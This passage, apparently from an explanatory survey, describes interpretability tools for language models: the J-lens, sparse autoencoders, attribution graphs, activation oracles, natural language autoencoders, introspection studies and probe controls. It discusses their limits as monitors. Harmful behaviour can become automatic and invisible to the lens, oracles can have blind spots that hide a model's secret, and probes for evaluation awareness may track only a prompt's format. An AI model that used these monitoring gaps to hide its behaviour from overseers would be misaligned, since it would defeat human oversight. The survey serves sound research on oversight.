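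In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model wrote the numbers from one to five and nothing about introspection, but in the grid, "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" ranked near the top while it counted. The words "halfway" and "done" also appeared, apparently tracking its progress. In the last few layers, these words gave way to the token the model was about to write.

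Other readouts from Sonnet 4.5 follow the same pattern. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The middle layers contain concepts related to the task, and the same word often ranks first across neighbouring tokens. In the final layers, the lens mostly predicts the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also had the model copy a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in a range of layers, and "thinking" and "imagine" also appeared. Near the output, the list switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

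A word in the grid may be one the model is about to write. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* separates the readout into predictions of nearby tokens and more important concepts. In the counting example, "halfway" and "done" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, so they were not just predictions of nearby text. Sometimes the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether such lists are noise, concepts with no one-word name, or real content that people fail to recognize.

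On the Hugging Face article's spider prompt, the J-lens recovered the hidden step earlier than the logit lens. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of Gemma's 34 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed any sign of a spider. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more systematically on six families of prompts whose unspoken intermediate concepts they knew in advance. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably in all six families, although its lead over the logit lens was small in two. On two-step questions, ablating a J-lens direction also changed the output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

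### The J-space

The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so enough J-lens directions can reproduce any activation exactly. Such a reconstruction is weak evidence of which concepts are active. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually at most 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. The part of a real activation that lies in the J-space is the closest match these limited combinations can produce.

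To choose the number of J-lens directions, they added directions one at a time and compared each improvement with that from a set of random directions. In the middle layers, the J-lens directions stopped doing better than the random ones after a median of about 25. Together, these 25 accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations beyond what the random set explained. Most of what the model represents at any moment is therefore outside the J-space.

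Twenty-five active directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, the lens showed nearly all of them after the first few, including ones the model had not reached yet. The model was presumably representing the category "animal", which the lens could show only as individual animal names.

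The small J-space part of an activation has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into a J-space part, which held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as sports, and then name it. At every token position, they swapped the chosen item for a different one, using either the J-space part or the remainder scaled to the same size. The new item appeared in the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials with the J-space part and 5 percent with the remainder.

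This result follows partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. Tasks other than naming a concept are a better test. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions across a wide band of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. The directions appear to matter for some kinds of reasoning, and much less for tasks the model can do by recognition or simple recall.

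### One word at a time

The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", an instruction hidden in material a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that they belong together. Many models split numbers into digits, so they may have no token for a number like 22 even if they represent it as a unit. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one of several attempts to extend the lens to longer expressions.

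Nanda and two colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, found an unexpected way around the limit in Chinese, where some single tokens express what takes several in English. In the Qwen model they studied, tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared after puns, lines of poetry and crossword clues, where the kind of text was unclear. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at recognizing puns and continuing rhymes. Ablating them had little effect, though, and Nanda calls the finding preliminary. If it is correct, models trained mainly on English may have similar representations that the J-lens cannot label.

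The list also leaves out the roles that concepts play, such as who bit whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether models use J-lens directions to assign such roles. Intervening on these directions had no detectable effect on which item the model assigned to which role, but steering along them shifted what two of the three models wrote about roles. So a direction can influence an answer about roles even if the model doesn't use it to keep track of them.

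Researchers have also tried to improve the readings in early layers. *R-lens* found that a modified version of the J-lens recovered hidden concepts better than the original on every model tested except the smallest, with larger gains on larger models. Another variant, the J++-lens, still uses one matrix per layer but estimates it differently.

### Replications

For his review, Nanda and his team built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts. He writes that they replicated the core claims, but the individual results were more mixed. Swapping concepts changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. Telling it to hold something in mind had a moderate effect. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words replicated well. On two-step factual questions, swapping in a new final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so the test did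 not show that Qwen used the middle step. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda suspects errors in his team's experiments or the limits of a weaker model.

The J-lens performed poorly in a separate attempt on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The logit lens ranked the model's actual next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. Refitting the J-lens on five times as many passages did not help.

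This first comparison has little bearing on Anthropic's main claims. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens in most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, and they consider this desirable because they want to see intermediate steps. The second GPT-2 comparison is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens still lost when scored on the next several tokens instead of just one, even though its design takes later tokens into account. In GPT-2 medium, its disadvantage was larger for tokens further ahead than for the nearest one.

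Neither comparison looked for unspoken intermediate concepts, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The results still give reason to doubt that the J-lens is better on every model. They also show that scores can be misleading. One altered version of the lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers just by ranking common tokens highly. Across 60 prompts, it produced only nine different top words, all common filler.

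### Is the J-space a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues named their study after global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. It holds that the brain does most of its work in specialized processes that run in parallel, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many of them can use. People can report that information and reason with it. The J-space has some of the same properties. It makes up a small part of the activations, the model can report what is in it, and several kinds of reasoning fail without it. Later layers also amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

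In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also list important differences between language models and the brain. For example, the models lack sustained activity that loops back through the same circuits, and they appear to hold 25 concepts at once, while human working memory holds three or four.

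Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of ignition, a sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. Anthropic then gave the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation shifted gradually with the blend, but from about 38 percent of the way through the layers it settled near one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this supports the comparison, but they doubt that the model's capacity limits are like those of humans.

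The study takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Nanda gives no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. Ostrow and colleagues are agnostic about it, and they show mathematically that directions chosen by averaging Jacobians can account for any share of the variation. The J-space's small share is therefore weak evidence for a workspace. Researchers can use the lens without settling these questions, because its usefulness depends only on whether its readings are accurate.

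### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not rely on the vocabulary. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. The first half converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. The second half tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimizes

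|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes active features. Suppose that activating a feature with strength 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.5. If λ is 0.1, the feature adds a penalty of 0.2 and is worth using. If λ is 0.3, it adds 0.6 and is not. Choosing λ therefore partly determines which concepts the researcher will find, and a high value can remove weak but important ones.

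The features come without names. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. A feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" because all of these passages mention it might also respond, more weakly, to every suspension bridge. Researchers can check a label by applying a lens to the feature's direction, which lists the words the feature makes the model more likely to say. A label that fits both the passages and these words is more likely to be right.

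An SAE can find concepts that have no one-word name and representations that the model never puts into words. When Gurnee and colleagues compared SAE features with the J-space, only a small fraction aligned with it, and the rest mostly related to syntax and bookkeeping. In some layers, the features most aligned with the J-space were amplified more strongly than the J-lens directions. The researchers take this as a sign that the J-lens only approximates the representations the model uses.

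To get this wider coverage, researchers have to collect activations, train a dictionary for each location they want to study, and label thousands of features. *J-Space* notes that the developers of Gemma Scope, a large public set of SAEs, described the cost of training such sets as a barrier for researchers outside big laboratories. Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, along with many more unimportant ones. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a concept can be present in an activation but missing from the list of features.

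### Attribution graphs

Lenses and SAEs list what is present at a particular point in the model. An attribution graph shows how the items on such a list contributed to one another and to the answer, on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active dictionary features and the possible output tokens. An arrow from one node to another carries a number, usually the strength of the first multiplied by the derivative of the second with respect to it:

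contribution = strength of source × ∂(target) / ∂(source).

Suppose a "spider" feature has strength 4, and each unit of it raises the score for "eight" by 0.5. A "legs" feature has strength 3 and raises the score by 0.4 per unit. The arrows from these features to "eight" then have weights of 2 and 1.2. Tracing the arrows backwards would show what activated "spider", perhaps the words "spins" and "webs". A full graph can have a huge number of arrows, so researchers remove the weakest and group similar features before reading it.

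Researchers typically hold the attention pattern fixed to keep these sums simple. The graph can then show what information attention copied from one token to another, but not why it copied from that token. Any gaps or bad labels in the dictionary also carry over to the graph. And because the derivatives describe small changes, they may mispredict the effect of a large one, such as removing "spider" altogether. The researcher has to remove it to find out.

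The J-lens and attribution graphs both use Jacobians. An attribution graph uses derivatives from one prompt, so it can show how the model reached its answer to that prompt. The J-lens averages derivatives over many prompts, which gives each direction a stable meaning, but it doesn't show the steps between "webs" and "eight". Anthropic had used attribution graphs to trace multi-step reasoning and rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the J-lens existed.

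### What each tool is good for

| Tool | Preparation | What it can find | What a reading supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of each property | Only properties chosen in advance | Activations differ in a regular way between cases with and without the property |
| Logit lens | None | Single tokens, mostly in later layers | The activation already points towards these output words |
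| J-lens | Derivatives from about 10 to 1,000 unlabelled passages | Single tokens, mostly in middle and later layers | On average across contexts, more of this activation would make these words more likely |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large set of activations, a trained dictionary and labels | Concepts with or without a one-word name | The activation resembles others that contained this feature |
| Attribution graph | Trained dictionaries, plus a new calculation for each prompt | Links between features on that prompt | These features probably contributed to this output |

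Running an existing J-lens takes little compute, with one matrix multiplication per layer followed by the usual output step. *Anthropic's J-lens*, a research engineer's analysis of its computational overhead, found that monitoring a small set of words while the model generates text adds almost none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists multi-step reasoning and planning among the tasks for which the lens has been useful. Anthropic has also used it to study deceptive acts and a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail, and to audit models before release.

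A sensible first step is to run whichever of these tools takes the least effort to run and see whether anything unexpected turns up. Nanda recommends using the J-lens to generate hypotheses early in an investigation. He expects many false positives and considers the lens much less useful for confirming a hypothesis, so a researcher still has to follow up a suspicious word with an intervention.

A word's absence from the lens's output is weaker evidence than its presence. The concept may have no single token, or it may be in an early layer that the lens reads badly. Training may also have made a behaviour so automatic that the model can produce it without the J-space, just as Sonnet 4.5 could continue a Spanish passage without using the representation of "Spanish" that the lens found. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic too, so they do not consider monitoring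 the J-space sufficient.

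## Can a language model put activations into words?

A lens gives a list of words and a sparse autoencoder gives a list of features, but someone still has to work out what the items mean together. Language models can summarize a document in a few sentences, so researchers have tried to get them to do the same for an activation. The resulting descriptions are much easier to read than a grid of top-ranked words, but harder to trust, because a language model can write a plausible description of an activation without having extracted anything from it.

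### From patching to question answering

The earliest methods needed no training. PatchScopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, take an activation from one prompt and patch it into another that asks for a description. For example, a researcher could take the activation at "Japan" in "the tallest mountain in Japan" and put it in place of the question mark in "Tell me about ?". If the activation represents Mount Fuji, the model may describe the mountain. But the model has never received a middle-layer activation at that point before, and often can't use it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) found that untrained models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about activations, probably because the models are sensitive to the prompt's format.

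Pan and colleagues instead trained a second model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task defined in their paper *LatentQA*. This training requires activations paired with correct answers. No ready-made set of these exists, so the researchers controlled what the activations should contain. They recorded activations from parts of conversations in which the assistant had been instructed to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder then learned to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?", with correct answers based on the instruction. On tasks such as uncovering a hidden instruction, the decoder did better than probes.

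### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues widened the training to produce activation oracles, which are meant to answer almost any question about a model's activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt gives the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes the prompt, the program adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, in an early layer:

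h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|.

This rescales v to the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 250, the program shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Activations differ greatly in length between layers, so the rescaling lets one oracle accept all of them. The oracle's remaining layers then process the placeholders like any other tokens, and the oracle writes an answer.

The training set has about a million examples. Some are Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, and others come from seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as questions such as "Is this statement true?" About 600,000 come from ordinary text and need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like. In these, the oracle receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after them. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters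 and 90 GPU-hours for one with 70 billion parameters.

A researcher can give the oracle a single activation, the activations from a passage, or the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt. The oracle can also read activations from fine-tuned versions of its model without further training. On four auditing tasks, including extracting secrets from models trained to keep them, the oracles matched or beat earlier tools for reading activations.

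An oracle can often answer correctly by recovering the nearby text from the activations and reasoning from it as any language model could, which researchers call text inversion. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people and gave the oracle activations from "My name is" followed by one of the names. The prompt didn't contain attributes such as the person's favourite food, so recovering the text would not help. The oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14 percent of the time, against about 5 percent for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. These scores are low, but the fine-tuned models had not learned the facts reliably. They answered more than 80 percent of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

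### Trouble with oracles

Researchers working under Neel Nanda tested the published oracles for Qwen3 on safety-related tasks, with mostly disappointing results. In one test, Qwen worked on maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. The team picked out 54 snippets of its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared word for word with both kinds of problem. The activations should have differed because the model was in a different situation. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing information. When the team asked for an arithmetic answer that Qwen had not yet written down, the oracle kept producing 10 and 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

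An AI judge also rated 49 percent of the oracle's answers about Qwen's reasoning as vague or generic. Answers like "the model is uncertain about the calculation" are hard to prove wrong. At about 2,300 points where Qwen was about to change course in its reasoning, the team asked the oracle why. About 10 percent of the explanations were correct and specific, and about 5 percent remained after the researchers removed those that a language model could have worked out from the preceding text. The oracle did show some sensitivity. For example, it detected mild steering towards pirates before Qwen's text had visibly changed.

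This work includes a control that would be useful in any oracle study, which is to run the oracle with no activations in its prompt. Qwen avoids certain topics that are politically sensitive in China. When given Qwen's activations, the oracle seemed to reveal what Qwen was withholding, but it revealed this information even more readily without them. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen, so it already had the information, and its training as an oracle had apparently weakened the censorship.

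The oracle's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used activations from text in which a model had already committed to recommending walking over driving, so the oracle's task should have been easy. From the same activations, the oracle answered correctly in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" The paper concludes that a negative result means little unless the researcher has shown that the same wording works on a case with a known answer. The improvement also calls for some caution, because an oracle that picked one of the two options at random would get 8 right on average, and 11 or more about one time in ten.

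A question can also help the oracle guess. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible reply even if the activation contains no such information. Oracles rarely decline to answer, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked one of their own oracles about a model's reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The oracle gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

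*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes part of this problem to the training questions. If the activations don't contain the answer, the oracle can reduce its training loss only by guessing well. To make new training data, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the activations on that text.

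More specialized training doesn't always improve an oracle, though. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) fine-tuned oracles on activations from models with a secret word and found that the oracles could develop blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor using such an oracle might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't hiding anything.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method that needs neither a question nor an answer key. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models. The activation verbaliser (AV) receives an activation h and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only this text and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average squared error,

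loss = E|h − AR(AV(h))|²,

where E stands for the average over many activations. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, but with a list of feature strengths in the middle where the NLA has a few paragraphs of English.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser gets a prompt to explain a vector, with a special token that the program replaces with the vector itself, h. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

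The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation).

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each passage. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers prompt Opus to imagine what a language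 model would be "thinking about" at the cut-off, so the summaries aren't neutral, and the verbaliser may learn some of Opus's assumptions along with the format.

Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those that lead to smaller errors more likely. For example, if four explanations give errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.25, the average is 0.30, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write texts like the second and fourth and less likely to write ones like the third. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the style it learned in the warm start. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time.

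The verbaliser receives no question, so it has no hint to guess from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this useful when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and the researchers doubt they would have thought to ask an oracle about Russian. They can also edit an explanation, reconstruct activations from both versions, and steer the model with the difference, AR(edited) − AR(original). In one experiment, this changed the rhyme at the end of a poem.

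The method takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each activation's explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Researchers therefore usually read only selected parts.

### Why the text can be wrong

The loss measures only how well the reconstructor recovers the activation. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "banana" for every activation from a French legal document, and the reconstructor learned to turn "banana" into the average activation for such documents. The pair could score well, but a human reader would learn nothing from the text. In some early runs without the warm start, the text did degenerate into gibberish while the FVE went up.

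Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still describe the activation wrongly. They compare this to the problem with chains of thought, where people mistake text that accompanies a process for a report on it.

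Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by altering the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. They paraphrased the text to destroy any code that depended on exact words, shuffled the bullet points to destroy any that depended on their order, and translated the text into French to destroy any that depended on English spelling. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the gap in FVE between the original and altered explanations didn't widen during training. Cutting the explanations to two or three sentences or rewriting them to remove contradictions lowered the FVE a lot, but both of these changes also remove information.

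The tests are good evidence against a code in the wording, but they can't detect one that depends on meaning. If the verbaliser names the wrong Korean king, the name still helps the reconstructor place the passage in Korean history, and it would help just as much if the explanation were translated into French. A false statement can therefore earn a reward because of the true information it implies.

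### Which claims to believe

False statements of this kind are common. To test which kinds of claims were accurate, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the text against it. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, and claims about specific details, such as supposed quotations, were right least often. Most of the false claims were related to the passage. For example, one explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean chronicle, when the passage discussed Korean historical records but not that one.

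Claims that recurred across explanations were also more likely to be true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the final one. They now give more weight to a claim that appears at several positions. This is sensible, but the explanations are not independent, since neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbaliser produces every explanation.

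On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to use the reconstructor to check whether an individual claim was true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked these findings from outside Anthropic. They tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of claims. Given a passage explaining that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The explanations still contained a lot of information, since a language model that saw only the explanation picked the true continuation of the passage from ten options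 97 to 99 percent of the time.

The figures for unsupported claims probably overstate NLAs' errors somewhat. A claim counted as supported only if the source text stated or implied it, so a correct description of a tentative inference in the model's activations could count as unsupported. This explanation does not apply to the Kristopher Ellis example.

Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, but when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. Neither result suggests that more training of the same kind will solve the problem.

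Lek and colleagues also found that the loss fails to reward some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly narrows this to left or right. The reconstructor has to give a single answer, and its best guess has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation, because the two remaining candidates cancel out. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", an explanation that rules out "up" is rewarded. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness with a smaller increase in confabulation.

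In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction, instead of describing the direction. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it and measuring how well the resulting activations match the direction. On Qwen3.6-27B, the examples matched unseen activations better than an NLA did, and they identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as the NLA. Someone still has to work out what the examples have in common, as when labelling sparse autoencoder features.

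Researchers can check an explanation's claims against the source text only when the claims are about that text. To check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, they need indirect evidence, such as whether such claims become rarer when the prompt is more realistic. A claim can also describe an activation's content correctly without describing how the model uses it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and leaves open whether it describes what the model goes on to compute.

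### Can a model report on itself?

The verbaliser is a retrained copy of the model whose activations it reads. Perhaps the original model could describe its own activations without retraining. In people this would be called introspection. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some researchers think introspection is closely related to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

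Asking a model what it is thinking proves little, because it could be imitating the many descriptions of thoughts in its training data. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this by putting a known concept into a model's activations so that its answers could be checked. He recorded a Claude model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text to get a direction for "all caps". He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, asked whether it noticed one, and added the direction while it answered. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

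Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and injection strength. Other models did so less often. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests a false alarm rate below about 3 percent.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, not just be in it. A model steered towards "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" because steering makes that word more likely everywhere. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed anything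 unusual, because "yes" doesn't follow directly from "love". He considers this only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

Lindsey also ran an experiment that did not ask the model about its inner states. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model described it as an accident. When he also injected the direction for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model described the word as intentional. It seems to have used its earlier activations to determine whether the word was its own.

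An injection might disturb the model and make it more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, so *Introspection or entropy?* tested whether injection also made open models more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated factual questions. It concludes that these models don't meet the conditions for introspection. Naming the right concept is weak evidence of introspection by itself, because steering a model towards a concept makes it talk about that concept.

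A commenter on *skepticism about introspection in llms* described a test whose results a bias towards "yes" can't explain. The experimenter injects a concept into one of five sentences and asks the model to identify the sentence. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time, and accuracy rose with model size. The commenter argues that success requires real access to internal states.

Language models may have less access to their own activations than some tests suggest. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models can't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input. A model might notice something odd about a sentence without representing the oddity as a fact about its own processing. Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw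 only the input did equally well, so the models' success did not require special access to their activations.

A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with only a 0.6 percent increase in false positives. Lindsey had similarly found that some older Claude models did better when trained not to refuse requests. A low score may therefore reflect a habit of denying inner states as well as an inability to detect them. However, training a model not to deny them could also make it more likely to agree that it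 has been tampered with.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), published on 4 December for the organization Eleos AI, reanalyzes a year of this research. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that factors other than introspection can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. He doesn't consider the question settled, because outsiders can't inject concepts into the most capable models, which are the most likely to be able to introspect. But since open models produce similar results without clearly introspecting, he argues that the companies behind the most capable ones now have to show that their models are different.

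## How can a real reading be told from an artefact?

Shiller objects that something other than introspection could explain the results of introspection studies. The same objection applies to probes, lenses and written explanations. An artefact is a result produced by the method or the data rather than by the property under study. Researchers detect artefacts with controls, comparisons that keep a suspected source of error but remove the property. If the tool does just as well on the control, the original result is not evidence for the property.

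### The probe may do the work

A flexible probe with enough training examples can learn almost any labelling of a set of activations, including a meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its activations. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be a verb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

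selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags may reflect its greater flexibility. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second, at 97.2 percent against 96.6, but the second had the higher selectivity, at 31.4 against 26.0.

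*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found that control accuracy dropped substantially. If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorize, it would have stayed the same. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing models or layers, because words may be easier to recognize in one model or layer than in another.

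A control probe trained on random labels should still be able to use the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed activations at various positions in a chain of thought. Some positions had higher success rates than others, so a probe could have identified the position and guessed from its success rate. The control shuffled labels only within each position, which kept each position's success rate the same. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

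### The data may do the work

A highly selective probe can still detect the wrong property if the positive and negative examples differ in more than one way. Suppose every test prompt in a dataset has lettered answer options and no ordinary prompt does. A probe that detects only the letters then separates tests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 1. If the researcher adds ordinary prompts with lettered options and tests without them, until all four combinations are equally common, the probe's AUROC falls to 0.5.

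*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) concludes that probes for evaluation awareness may react to a prompt's layout and give false confidence to anyone using them as monitors. It rewrote prompts into different formats and matched their lengths before probing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study used only linear probes on one model, so it doesn't rule out a signal in some other form. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova that did recover a genuine signal, by training on pairs in which format and context varied separately.

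Another way to match data is to keep the text the same and change the task. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the question before the passage asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens readout. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The passage alone can't explain the difference, but the wording of the question might, since the same study found that mentioning a concept could bring it into the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it.

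Matching examples controls only for differences the researcher has thought of, so probes also need testing on material from a new source. Unsupervised methods don't solve the problem, because a search for truth without labels may find some other prominent distinction in the data. For deception, researchers also disagree about how to label the examples.

### The text alone may be enough

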